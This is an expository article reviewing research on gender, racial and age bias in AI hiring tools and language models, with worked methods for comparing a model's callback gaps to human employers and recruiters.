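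The groups usually ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, so most of the preferences seem to have come from early luck rather than from the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4's most extreme result may be an exception, because the model's choices were more similar across runs. This could mean it had a fixed preference for certain names or positions in the list.

The player loses nothing in this game by sticking with a successful group, because no other choice would do better. It is a worse strategy when the groups differ. In another version, each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% chance of success compared with 75% to 85% for the others. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, and doubling the number of hires didn't improve their accuracy.

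Making the models' answers more random had little effect on the sorting. The sorting fell when Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10%, since a player who fails is more likely to try other groups. Adding diversity to the stated goal reduced it the most, to below the level of random choice in nearly every model. But Wu and colleagues point out that such a goal could lead to fewer successful hires if groups really differ in, for example, education.

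The game differs greatly from ordinary résumé screening. Players learned within seconds whether a hire had worked out, which employers rarely do, and they knew nothing about the applicants except their group. In a similar task about resettling refugees, most models sorted people less by ethnicity when they were also given each person's age and education. A tool that judges each résumé in a new session can't learn from earlier hires.

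The risk is greater for a hiring agent that keeps a record of past hires and how they turned out. A standard model audit would miss any preference the agent developed from that record, because the auditor would start with an empty one. Averaging results over many employers could also hide such preferences if agents at different companies came to prefer different groups.

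## Comparing a model's choices with who holds each job

Some researchers compare a model's choices with the existing workforce instead of with employers' callbacks. They check whether the model picks men for jobs that men mostly hold and women for jobs that women mostly hold. This can show whether a model has picked up occupational stereotypes, but matching the workforce isn't a standard of fair treatment. A model that chose between otherwise identical men and women in the same proportions as the workforce would often be far more biased than the employers in field experiments.

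### A choice between Mr. X and Ms. X

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave each of 332,044 job ads from an Indian government website to six small open-weight models released in 2024. For each ad, the models had to recommend either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" for an interview, and the prompt described the two as equally qualified. There were no résumés, so the applicants differed only in their titles.

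The table shows how often each model chose the woman, first with the original prompt and then with the two titles in reverse order.

| Model | Original order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite-3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma-2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

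Much of the range in the original order, from 1.4% to 87.3%, was due to word order. Ministral nearly always chose the title in the same position, so over both orders it had almost no preference for either sex. On average, only two of the six models favoured men and three favoured women, although the paper's abstract describes most of them as favouring men. Because the applicants were otherwise identical, even a slight preference could also decide nearly every choice.

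The choices followed occupational stereotypes. Llama-3.1, whose overall result hardly depended on the candidates' order, chose the woman for 31% of construction ads and 50% of personal care ads. About 2% of the ads asked for a man or a woman, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared the model's choices with these requests rather than with the makeup of the workforce. Llama-3.1 chose women more often in occupations where more ads asked for them, with a correlation of 0.84 across broad occupational groups and 0.48 across detailed occupations. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the ads that asked for one sex, so employers' requests alone don't explain it.

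### The dissimilarity index

To measure how strongly a model sorts men and women into different jobs, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the dissimilarity index:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\left|\frac{F_o}{F}-\frac{M_o}{M}\right|$$

$F_o$ is the number of ads in occupation $o$ for which the model chose the woman, and $F$ is the number across all occupations. $M_o$ and $M$ are the same counts for men. The index is 0 if the ads won by women and the ads won by men are spread across occupations in the same way, and 1 (or 100%) if no occupation has ads won by both. If a model sees 100 ads for drivers and 100 for carers, and chooses the woman for 40 of the driving jobs and 60 of the caring jobs, the index is 20%.

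The index is hard to compare between models that choose women at very different rates. Ministral's was 50%, but it chose women so rarely that most of those choices were for ads that asked for a woman. The researchers therefore adjusted each model's results so that women won half of the ads. A model gives each possible answer a probability, and they changed how high the woman's probability had to be for her to count as chosen. After this adjustment, the index ranged from 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma. In the example with drivers and carers, 38% would mean choosing the woman for 31 of the driving jobs and 69 of the caring jobs. Tossing a coin for each ad would give an index of about 4% at most, so chance explains little of this sorting.

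An employer would normally use a model's answers, not its adjusted probabilities, and the two can differ a lot. Llama-3.1's index was 8% for its actual answers and about 25% after balancing. The balanced figures are better evidence of what a model associates with each sex than of what it would do in use.

Sorting can also affect pay. After balancing, the jobs for which Gemma chose women advertised about half the pay of those for which it chose men. Llama-3 sorted women into somewhat better-paid jobs.

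A low index doesn't show that a model is fair. A model that chose the man for 90% of the ads in every occupation would score zero. When the applicants are identical, a fair model would have an index close to zero and also choose women about half the time.

### Bias that doesn't follow the workforce

An older experiment found bias that had little connection to who held the jobs. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. A screening tool can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. The researchers put different names on 554 real résumés from nine occupations and selected the closest 10% for each job.

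Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for gender. Men's names did better in 14, women's names did better in three, and the other ten showed no clear difference. Women's names did better for engineers (15% women), marketing and sales managers (48%) and other sales workers (56%), but not for human resources workers (77%). Wilson and Caliskan concluded that the models had a general preference for men and White people rather than a separate stereotype for each occupation. But nine occupations are too few to rule out a modest link between the models' choices and who holds each job, and all three results in women's favour came from the same model.

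The racial result is less certain. White names did better in 85% of the tests when they were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, a ratio that roughly matches the difference in population. When the researchers used equally common names, Black names did better in 52% of the tests and White names in 22%. Their 2025 summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, repeats the 85% figure but leaves out the reversal. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because all three models were built on one from 2023 and, unlike current chat models, none of them reads a résumé and writes a judgment.

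### What the workforce figures contain

Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation. Employers may have turned women away for decades, and many of the men they hired instead may still be working. Fewer women may have trained for the work, and some who did may never have applied. Some women may prefer other jobs, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite research in which women put more weight than men on flexible hours and short commutes. The 20% reflects all of these influences, but none of them distinguishes a man and a woman who have trained for the work and applied with the same résumé.

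Suppose 500 men and 500 women with matching résumés apply for jobs in an occupation where 20% of workers are women. If a model calls back 100 people in the same proportions as the workforce, it calls back 80 men and 20 women. The callback rates are 16% and 4%, a gap of 12 percentage points in favour of men. The line that Galos and Coppock fitted to field experiments predicts a gap of only 1.4 points for this occupation, so employers would call back about 53 men and 47 women. In the threshold model, copying the workforce amounts to a shift of 0.76 standard deviations against women, compared with 0.08 for the employers.

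The table shows the same calculation for three of Wilson and Caliskan's occupations, again assuming that equal numbers of men and women apply and 10% of them are called back. A ratio below 1 means women get fewer callbacks than men.

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Callback ratio (women to men) if a model copies the workforce | Callback ratio predicted from field experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
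| Engineers | 15% | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Marketing and sales managers | 48% | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Human resources workers | 77% | 3.26 | 1.38 |

A model that chose men and women in proportion to their share of each job would do little harm where those shares are already similar. In marketing and sales management, it would even treat the sexes more equally than some employers do. Braun and colleagues found that White women got 18% fewer callbacks than White men for the management jobs in their experiment. In engineering, a woman would get fewer than one callback for every five that went to a man with an identical résumé. In human resources, men would be disadvantaged almost as much as women would be in occupations where women hold a quarter of the jobs.

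### Invented workers and real applicants

Workforce figures make more sense as a reference when a model invents people. A novelist or designer who asks for 100 typical engineers may want them to resemble real engineers. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. In the typical occupation, two of the models gave every worker the same gender. All four portrayed most chefs as women, although women are 23% of American chefs. Gemini 2.5 portrayed 99.9% of housekeepers as Hispanic. Even for this purpose, van der Linden and colleagues treat the official figures as a description, not an ideal.

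The gender stereotypes a model shows when it invents workers are a poor guide to how it chooses between applicants. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* tested a small version of Olmo 3 and found that the odds of an invented secretary being a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for an invented carpenter. But when Wang and colleagues had that model and 28 others choose between job applicants, women's average advantage hardly depended on how many women held the job.

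### Comparing the slopes

A better way to use workforce figures is to treat the model as another employer and measure its gender gradient. An auditor would test the model in many occupations, using the employer's own selection rule, and fit a line to its callback gaps as Galos and Coppock did for employers. If the model treated identical men and women equally in every occupation, its line would be flat at zero, whereas the employers' line rises by 8.15 points.

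The height of the line matters as well as its slope. A model that favoured women by two points in every job would have a slope of zero, but it would still be biased. It would match the average employer in jobs where 62% of workers are women, but it would also favour women in jobs where nearly all workers are men and employers tend to favour men. If the model's callback rates are far from those of employers, the auditor should convert both sets of gaps to shifts in score before comparing the lines.

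Wang and colleagues estimated a gradient for models by ranking the occupations by their share of women and testing whether women's advantage changed with the rank. The table converts their results into the rate at which a model would choose a woman over an equally qualified man, for an occupation of average pay and size.

| Models | Occupation with the fewest women | Occupation with the most women |
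|---|---|---|
| 9 base models | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 20 post-trained models | 52.5% | 53.5% |

The base models' choices followed who holds each job, with a gradient that was small but statistically significant. The gradient was not significant in the post-trained models, but in matched pairs of models, post-training did not detectably change it.

The models' gradient appears to be much smaller than employers'. If employers call back 20% of men, their line implies that the log odds of a callback for women, relative to men, rise by about 0.5 as the share of women in an occupation goes from 0 to 100%. The estimate for the post-trained models was 0.04, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was about 0.09. The comparison is rough because the models chose between two applicants whose sex was stated outright, while employers decided on callbacks after seeing names. Wang and colleagues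 also adjusted for each occupation's pay, which Galos and Coppock did not. But these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The biases also differ in direction. Employers on average favour men in mostly male occupations, whereas the post-trained models favoured women in both mostly male and mostly female ones. In engineering or construction, the models would therefore reverse the typical employer's preference. Wang and colleagues compared models with employers only on averages, where the models seem merely to exaggerate employers' preferences, because women had a 4% advantage with employers and a 13% advantage with models.

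Women's advantage with the models was also larger in higher-paying occupations. Park and Oh found no clear link of this kind in the American field experiments.

A smaller audit also found little connection with the workforce. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format under men's and women's names. They chose finance and healthcare because these are at opposite ends of Japan's workforce by gender. Women's advantage was slightly larger in mostly male finance (0.23 standard deviations of the score differences) than in mostly female healthcare (0.19). If the models followed the same gradient as employers, the advantage would be larger in healthcare, though two industries are too few to establish a gradient.

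Gao and colleagues' audit could provide a closer comparison with field experiments, because it used names and yes-or-no callbacks. They reported only overall gaps, but they recorded a job title for every posting, so they could match the titles to occupations and estimate gradients without running the models again. The audit had about 48,000 pairs, which we can suppose are spread over 100 occupations. Even if a model's gaps scattered around the line as widely as employers' do, the standard error of its gradient would then be about 1.5 points, small enough to distinguish a flat line from a gradient of 8 points. But all the jobs were entry-level, with titles such as analyst or assistant, so they may include few of the most male and most female occupations.

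Wang and colleagues found no clear link between Black applicants' advantage and the share of Black workers in an occupation. American field experiments provide no estimate of this relationship for comparison.

### Checking who is actually selected

Composition is more useful for checking what happens to real applicants, who differ in training and in where they apply. The right comparison is then with the qualified applicant pool, the people who applied and met the job's requirements.

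Suppose a company receives 1,000 qualified applications for engineering jobs, and its tool shortlists 84 men and 16 women. The shortlist has about the same share of women as the occupation, so a comparison with workforce figures would show nothing unusual. But if 300 of the qualified applicants were women, the tool shortlisted about 5% of the women and 12% of the men. If only 100 were women, it shortlisted 16% of the women and about 9% of the men. The same shortlist could therefore suggest bias against women or against men, depending on who applied.

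A difference in how often the model selects qualified applicants from each group is a reason to audit the model, but it doesn't prove unequal treatment, because qualified applicants can still differ in experience or skill. The company should also check whether the job needs the requirements that define "qualified", since an unnecessary requirement can remove one group before the comparison begins.

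Workforce figures can also reveal a problem with the applicant pool. If women hold 30% of similar jobs nearby but send only 10% of a company's applications, the company's reputation or the wording of its ads may be discouraging them from applying.

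## People and models judging the same applicants

A model audit and a field experiment usually differ in their résumés, vacancies and years as well as their judges. Some researchers remove the other differences by having people and a model judge the same applicants. The jobs, names and period then match, and the base rate also matches if both must shortlist the same number of applicants.

### What the same files can settle

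The applicants can even be real. Suppose $q$ is the gap in pass rates that the groups' qualifications alone would produce, and $b_H$ and $b_M$ are the gaps that people and the model add through bias. The difference between the two observed gaps is then

$$(q+b_H)-(q+b_M)=b_H-b_M$$

Comparing the recruiters' gap with the model's cancels out the applicants' qualifications, but it shows only how far apart the two biases are. If recruiters pass men 4 points more often than women and a model passes women 10 points more often than men, they are 14 points apart, and either might be treating equally good applicants alike. The cancellation also assumes that recruiters and the model give the same weight to each qualification. A model that gives certificates more weight than recruiters do will favour whichever group holds more of them, even if gender and race don't affect its decisions. Fictitious applicants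 who differ only in name avoid both problems, because the difference in qualifications, $q$, is then zero.

The weak point in these comparisons is usually the human participants. Unlike employers in a correspondence experiment, who have real vacancies to fill and don't know about the experiment, volunteers lose nothing by choosing badly and may try to look fair. *Ethnocultural Identity and Hiring Decisions* (Devos, du Bois and colleagues, 2026) examines this wish to look good, known as social desirability, among professional recruiters judging fictitious applicants. If volunteers hide a bias that they would act on at work, the study underestimates human bias and the model looks more biased by comparison.

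### Interviews scored by recruiters and by software

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, used real applicants and recruiters who didn't know they were in an experiment. In 2024 the researchers advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and 1,019 applicants recorded answers to five interview questions. A commercial AI tool and at least one of four professional recruiters scored each interview.

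The tool uses RoBERTa, an older, non-chatbot language model, to extract features from a transcript, and a second model turns these into a score. The company had trained the second model on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. The recruiters used the same scoring guide but watched or listened to the recordings.

The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored men 0.11 higher than women, though the recruiters' gap could be due to chance. On average, the tool scored under-represented minorities, who in this sample were mostly Black and Hispanic, 0.19 higher than other applicants, and the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. The table shows who would reach a shortlist of the highest-scoring quarter.

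| Group | Share of those interviewed | Share of recruiters' shortlist | Share of AI tool's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

These shares imply that the recruiters would shortlist about 27% of the men and 23% of the women, while the tool would shortlist 19% of the men and 30% of the women. The tool's gap in favour of women is therefore more than twice the recruiters' gap in favour of men. (Avery and colleagues report a larger difference for the top 10%, but the recruiters gave so many tied scores that their top 10% and top 25% are the same people.)

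These are gaps between real applicants, so they don't show that the recruiters or the tool were biased. The tool did not receive the applicants' names, gender or race. Women may have given better answers, or described their work in ways the tool had learned to score highly. The recruiters may have reacted to voices or appearance, which the tool did not receive. Researchers could narrow down the explanations by having recruiters score some of the transcripts without the recordings.

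Avery and colleagues also checked which scores better predicted what happened to the applicants. Roughly a year after the applications, they found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of the applicants. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Outcome | AI tool's score | Recruiters' score |
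|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2* | +3.9* |
| Found work, if unemployed when applying | +7.9* | +1.2 |
| Senior job title | +6.1* | −1.2 |

The tool did better on every outcome, though its score alone explained only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role. When the researchers put both scores in the same analysis, the tool's advantage was significant at the 10% level for the first two outcomes and at the 1% level for seniority. But seniority wasn't in the plan they registered in advance, and some applicants may already have held senior jobs when they applied.

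Better prediction doesn't show that women deserved the tool's higher scores. A tool could rank women accurately among themselves, and men among themselves, while giving every woman a few points too many. Avery and colleagues found that success rose about as steeply with the score for women as for men. To detect undeserved points, they would have to check whether women and men with the same score did equally well later. Even that test would work only if the employers who hired them treated women and men fairly.

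The recruiters' ratings of later answers closely followed their rating of the first (correlations above 0.80, against about 0.5 for the tool), which suggests that first impressions carried over. They also gave higher scores later in the day, when their scores predicted new jobs less well. Random error like this can hide a preference, so the gender gap in the recruiters' scores may understate how much they favoured men.

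The interview format also affected who reached the shortlist. Only 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, while 85% of a control group with no interview confirmed their interest. Women's completion rate was about 5 percentage points lower than men's. If 42% of the men and 37% of the women finish, the tool would shortlist about 8 of every 100 men invited and 11 of every 100 women, while the recruiters would shortlist 11 men and 8 or 9 women. Telling applicants that AI would assess them made little difference to completion, so the recorded format itself seems to have put them off.

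### Résumés judged by people and GPT models

In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025), eight students and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rated 736 real résumés for experience, skills, education and certificates. Four students rated each résumé, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They then compared four racial or ethnic groups with White applicants, and men with women, on each of the four criteria.

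GPT-4's ratings differed more between groups than the students' did in 11 of the 20 comparisons, and less in the other nine. The average difference was 0.24 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.25 for the students. The few clear contrasts between GPT-4 and the students went in both directions. On experience, the students' ratings differed by 0.77 between Asian and White applicants, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4. On certificates, GPT-4's ratings differed by 0.38 between men and women, compared with 0.03 for the students. Vaishampayan and colleagues don't say which group was rated higher. The résumés were real, so some of these differences may reflect qualifications.

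In *Humans vs GPTs*, Lippens (2024) gave people and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) the same hiring task. The models showed less ethnic bias than the people, and GPT-4 slightly favoured some minorities. The models also accepted more applicants. Acceptance rates can therefore differ even when the applications are the same, and gaps in percentage points may still need converting to shifts in score.

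*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), a larger experiment published by the Inter-American Development Bank, compared recruiters' choices with an AI model's rather than measuring bias. In 2020, 277 recruiters in Ecuador each chose between two applicants for each of ten vacancies. They believed they were paid consultants testing a recruitment platform. The two applicants had similar qualifications, and in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants. The researchers later gave the same pairs to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

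They ran the model 277 times in each of three ways. "Robots" got only the task, "Avatars" also got a description of a particular recruiter to imitate, and "Clones" saw only the parts of each application that this recruiter had opened. A fourth team chose at random. The researchers took the Robots' majority choice in each pair as the reference, and modelled the chance that recruiter $i$ would agree with it in pair $j$ as

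$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j(\mu_i-\beta_j)}}$$

$\mu_i$ measures how machine-like recruiter $i$'s choices are, $\beta_j$ is the value of $\mu$ at which a recruiter has a 50% chance of agreeing on pair $j$, and $\alpha_j$ measures how sharply pair $j$ separates machine-like recruiters from others. The table gives each team's average $\mu$ in standard deviations of the human scores.

| Team | Distance from the average human recruiter |
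|---|---|
| Robots | +1.77 |
| Avatars | +1.53 |
| Clones | +0.80 |
| Random choice | −0.30 |

People's choices were much closer to random than to the Robots' choices. Hiding the parts of each application that a recruiter hadn't opened closed nearly half of the remaining gap between the Avatars and people, so much of the disagreement probably arose because people read less of each application.

Abril and colleagues suggest that choosing almost at random may be fair when applicants are equally good, but their measure can't show that the recruiters were fair. Suppose the model always picked the applicant with slightly more experience, while the recruiters always picked the Ecuadorian over the Venezuelan. If experience were unrelated to nationality, the two would agree half the time, and the recruiters would look random despite choosing entirely by nationality. The researchers don't report how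 often people and models chose the woman, the migrant or the gay applicant, so their results can't be used as a human benchmark or to measure a model's bias.

### What people do with biased advice

Many employers show a model's recommendation to a recruiter instead of letting the model decide. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when that recommendation is biased. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 online participants across 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

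In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two qualified applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. Participants first chose without advice, then saw simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of bias. The researchers told them only that the study was about whether AI agreed with people and saved time.

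Four qualified men competed for three places, so every valid choice had either a White or a non-White majority. The table shows how often the AI favoured the White applicants and how often participants then chose a White majority.

| Advice | AI favoured White, well-paid jobs | People chose White majority | AI favoured White, poorly paid jobs | People chose White majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
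| Balanced | Equal | 49% | Equal | 54% |
| Usually favoured White | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Usually favoured others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favoured White | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favoured others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People followed the advice closely in both directions. When they chose a White majority 75% of the time, the callback rate was 87.5% for White applicants and 62.5% for the others, a gap of 25 points. Without advice, the gap in well-paid jobs was less than one point.

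Doubting the AI didn't reliably protect people from its influence. Some participants called the recommendations unimportant, yet the most biased advice still changed their choices by about 4 points on average when it matched racial stereotypes, favouring White men for well-paid jobs and other applicants for poorly paid ones. When the advice reversed those stereotypes, it changed these participants' choices by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people noticed the bias more easily when it matched a familiar stereotype. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

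The design probably exaggerates how much recruiters would defer. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI and had little other basis for choosing. Recruiters might resist advice to pass over someone clearly better. The moderate bias came from the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested, so its size is weak evidence of how biased current chat models are. But deference would matter even if a model's bias were small or favoured minorities, because participants followed bias in either direction.

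### People alone and people with a model

For an employer that leaves the final choice to recruiters, the useful comparison is between recruiters working alone and recruiters working with the model. If $h$ is the recruiters' own callback gap, $m$ the model's, and $\lambda$ the weight recruiters give its advice, a simple estimate of the gap when they work together is

$$(1-\lambda)h+\lambda m$$

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, switching from advice that always favoured non-White men to advice that always favoured White men raised the share of White majorities by 81 points in well-paid jobs and 71 in poorly paid ones. That puts $\lambda$, the weight given to the model's advice, between about 0.7 and 0.8. If recruiters have a two-point gap in favour of White applicants and the model has a one-point gap in favour of Black applicants, the combined gap is 0.4 points in favour of Black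 applicants when $\lambda$ is 0.8, and 1.4 points in favour of White applicants when it is 0.2.

The estimate doesn't apply if the model filters applications before a recruiter sees them, because the recruiter can't call back anyone the model rejected. The overall ratio of White to Black callback rates is then the model's ratio multiplied by the recruiters' ratio. If the model passes 40% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and recruiters call back 25% and 23% of those they see, the final rates are about 10.0% and 9.7%. The overall ratio is 1.04, compared with 1.09 for the recruiters alone. An employer could get very different results from the same model depending on whether it advises recruiters on every applicant or filters applicants first.

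Working with AI can also change how recruiters search. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the combination produced the fairest lists. Kaya and Bogers's explanation is that recruiters' later manual searches were fairer when they had looked at the AI's candidates first. Averaging the two methods' results could also produce a fairer list than either alone, but only if their biases ran in opposite directions.

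Kaya and Bogers's result is more encouraging than that of Wilson and colleagues, but the participants had different tasks. Kaya and Bogers studied people who could look for candidates beyond the AI's list, while Wilson and colleagues gave people five applicants and four minutes. An employer could test its own arrangement by randomly giving recruiters the model's advice on some vacancies and not others, then comparing the callback gaps.

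### Agreement and disagreement with separate experiments

Lippens's result best fits the separate experiments, in which American employers tend to favour White names while most newer models show small gaps or favour minorities. Avery and colleagues' results are similar on race, and their tool favoured women, as most recent chat models do. But the audits of chat models changed names on otherwise identical résumés, while Avery and colleagues' tool scored different people's answers, so the similarity doesn't show a common cause.

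In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people choosing without advice picked applicants of different races at about equal rates, which seems to contradict the field experiments. One reason may be that the participants were volunteers, and résumés that mentioned groups such as a Black Student Union made race obvious. The experiment was also too small to detect a typical employer's bias. Each participant made one choice without advice, so even with all 528 choices, the margin of error on the gap would be about four percentage points. At this experiment's 75% callback rate, the large employers' shift of 0.07 standard deviations would produce a gap of about two points.

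Other comparisons favour people over AI. Recruiters did better than the matching system on gender in Kaya and Bogers's comparison, and in the repeated hiring game, people sorted invented groups into separate jobs less than models did. Neither task resembles giving a chat model one résumé and asking for a yes or no. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* points out that the game's human score came from an earlier psychology experiment, so the people and models weren't tested together.

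VoxDev's summary of the five-model audit that found lower scores for Black men recommends human oversight as a remedy. Oversight might help if recruiters judge applicants before seeing the model's scores, because they would then have their own opinion to compare with the advice. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this, because they always showed the advice alongside the résumés.

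## Deciding whether a model's bias is large or small

An employer choosing between a model and its recruiters has to compare their biases under similar conditions. A fair comparison takes five steps.

1. Fix the decision and the employer. If the tool would reject applicants on its own, compare it with the recruiters it would replace. If it would advise recruiters, compare their decisions with and without it. A test of the company's own recruiters makes the best benchmark, and experiments on similar employers are the next best.
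2. Match the conditions. Use the same kinds of job, the same names and résumés of similar strength. Match the selection rate too, for example by having the model score every applicant and then accepting the same share as the recruiters do.
3. Put both results in the same measures. With both groups' callback rates, anyone can calculate the gap, the ratio and the shift in score.
4. Carry both margins of error. If $s_M$ and $s_E$ are the standard errors of the model's gap and the employers' gap, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{s_M^2+s_E^2}$.
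5. Compare the model with the spread of employers as well as their average. A model with an average bias may still be more biased than most employers.

### Two models and 108 employers

Two models from the audit by Gao and colleagues show how much these steps matter. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that clearly favoured White names, by 2.12 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points. Both models are old, so the comparison illustrates the method better than it describes current tools.

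The benchmark is the experiment with large employers, in which Kline and colleagues found an average gap of 2.1 points in favour of White names and a standard deviation between companies of 1.9 points. The audit used names from the same lists and a similar mix of firms. The selection rates don't match at all. The jobs match less well than the names and firms, because Gao and colleagues chose entry-level postings by title words such as "analyst" and "coordinator", while the employers in the experiment included restaurants and car dealers.

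In percentage points, GPT-3.5-turbo looks like an average employer. Its gap differs from the employers' by less than 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5. Llama's gap is about one point larger than the employers' and in the opposite direction, which puts it 2.7 standard deviations below their average.

Standard deviations are a poor guide to rank here because most companies' gaps are below the average and a few are far above it. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps closely follow a log-normal curve. On that curve, about 65% of companies have a smaller gap than GPT-3.5-turbo. If we ignore direction, about 80% have a smaller gap than Llama. Llama's preference for Black names has no clear counterpart among these companies.

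### The same comparison with callback rates

GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of applicants and Llama 42%, compared with 24% for the employers. The threshold model can estimate what each model's gap would be if it kept the same bias but called back only 24%:

$$\text{gap}=\Phi\!\left(z+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)-\Phi\!\left(z-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right),\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(0.24)\approx-0.71$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's shift in score, calculated from its published callback rates. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive figures favour White names.

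| | Large employers | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback rate | 24% | 91% | 42% |
| Published gap, points | +2.1 (1.7 to 2.4) | +2.1 (1.8 to 2.4) | −3.0 (−3.5 to −2.5) |
| Shift in score | +0.07 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Gap at a 24% callback rate | +2.1 | +4.1 (3.5 to 4.7) | −2.4 (−2.8 to −2.0) |
| Employers with a smaller published gap, in either direction | – | 65% | 80% |
| Employers with a smaller gap, at a 24% callback rate | – | 90% | 70% |

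GPT-3.5-turbo goes from average to about twice as biased as the average employer, a difference far too large to be chance. Llama's bias still runs in the opposite direction from the employers', but it is now close to theirs in size, and the remaining difference in size could be chance. If each employer called back about a quarter of applicants, using GPT-3.5-turbo would leave the gap at the average car dealer in the experiment about the same and quadruple the gap at the average bank.

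Kline and colleagues also measured companies' gaps in log odds, so the comparison can be checked without converting the models' gaps to a 24% callback rate. The average company's gap was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.12. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is 0.26, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the average. Llama's is −0.12, about average in size.

The intervals understate the uncertainty in these estimates. Moving GPT-3.5-turbo from a 91% callback rate to 24% is a long extrapolation, and Karvonen and Marks found that some models' gaps grew more than the threshold model predicts when a prompt told them to be selective. The intervals also reflect only one prompt, and changing the prompt can alter a gap by much more than half a point. For Llama, whose weights are public, an auditor could avoid the extrapolation by measuring how likely the model is to answer "yes" for each applicant and counting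 the top 24% as callbacks.

The employers' figure is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many applications they opened. If they opened only half, they called back about half of the applicants they considered, and their shift was about 0.10 rather than 0.07. GPT-3.5-turbo would then be about a quarter more biased than the average employer, rather than twice as biased, and Llama's bias would be smaller than the average employer's.

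### When many employers use the same model

The employers that Kline and colleagues studied differed widely in how much they discriminated. If many of them bought the same model, they would all get the same bias. Bone and colleagues studied this risk by having the ten pairs of base and post-trained models described earlier choose between two applicants for a vacancy.

An applicant counted as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant in most of 20 trials. The share of applicants excluded this way rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If a coin toss decided which applicant each model preferred, the share would be about 1%.

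Most of the increase in exclusion is probably not due to bias. The post-trained models agreed more with each other mainly because they had become better at matching applicants to vacancies, and if all ten had always picked the better applicant, they would have excluded half of all applicants. Every model also compared each applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, whereas a real applicant who loses to one rival can apply elsewhere. The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the task. When the models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, it rose from less than 1% with the base models to around half with the post-trained ones.

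The differences between groups are better evidence of bias, because the groups had the same qualifications. The post-trained models excluded between 12.2% and 21.7% of applicants across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. Age mattered most, with 20.1% of older applicants excluded and 14.5% of younger ones. The résumés signalled age through graduation dates, which implied that the applicant was over 45 or under 35.

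Post-training lowered older applicants' chance of being chosen by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the chance fell in eight of the ten models. After post-training, all ten favoured younger applicants, by 1 to 13 percentage points. In Olmo 3, nearly all of the change came in the first stage of post-training.

By this measure, the models look much more biased against older people than the large employers do. The models' average age gap after post-training was 5.7 points in a choice between two applicants, equivalent to a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. The employers' gap was 0.6 points, or about 0.02 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the models were tested on graduate jobs and a wider difference in age, but those differences would need a very large effect to explain a tenfold difference in bias. An employer that audits a model only for race and gender could miss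 its largest bias.

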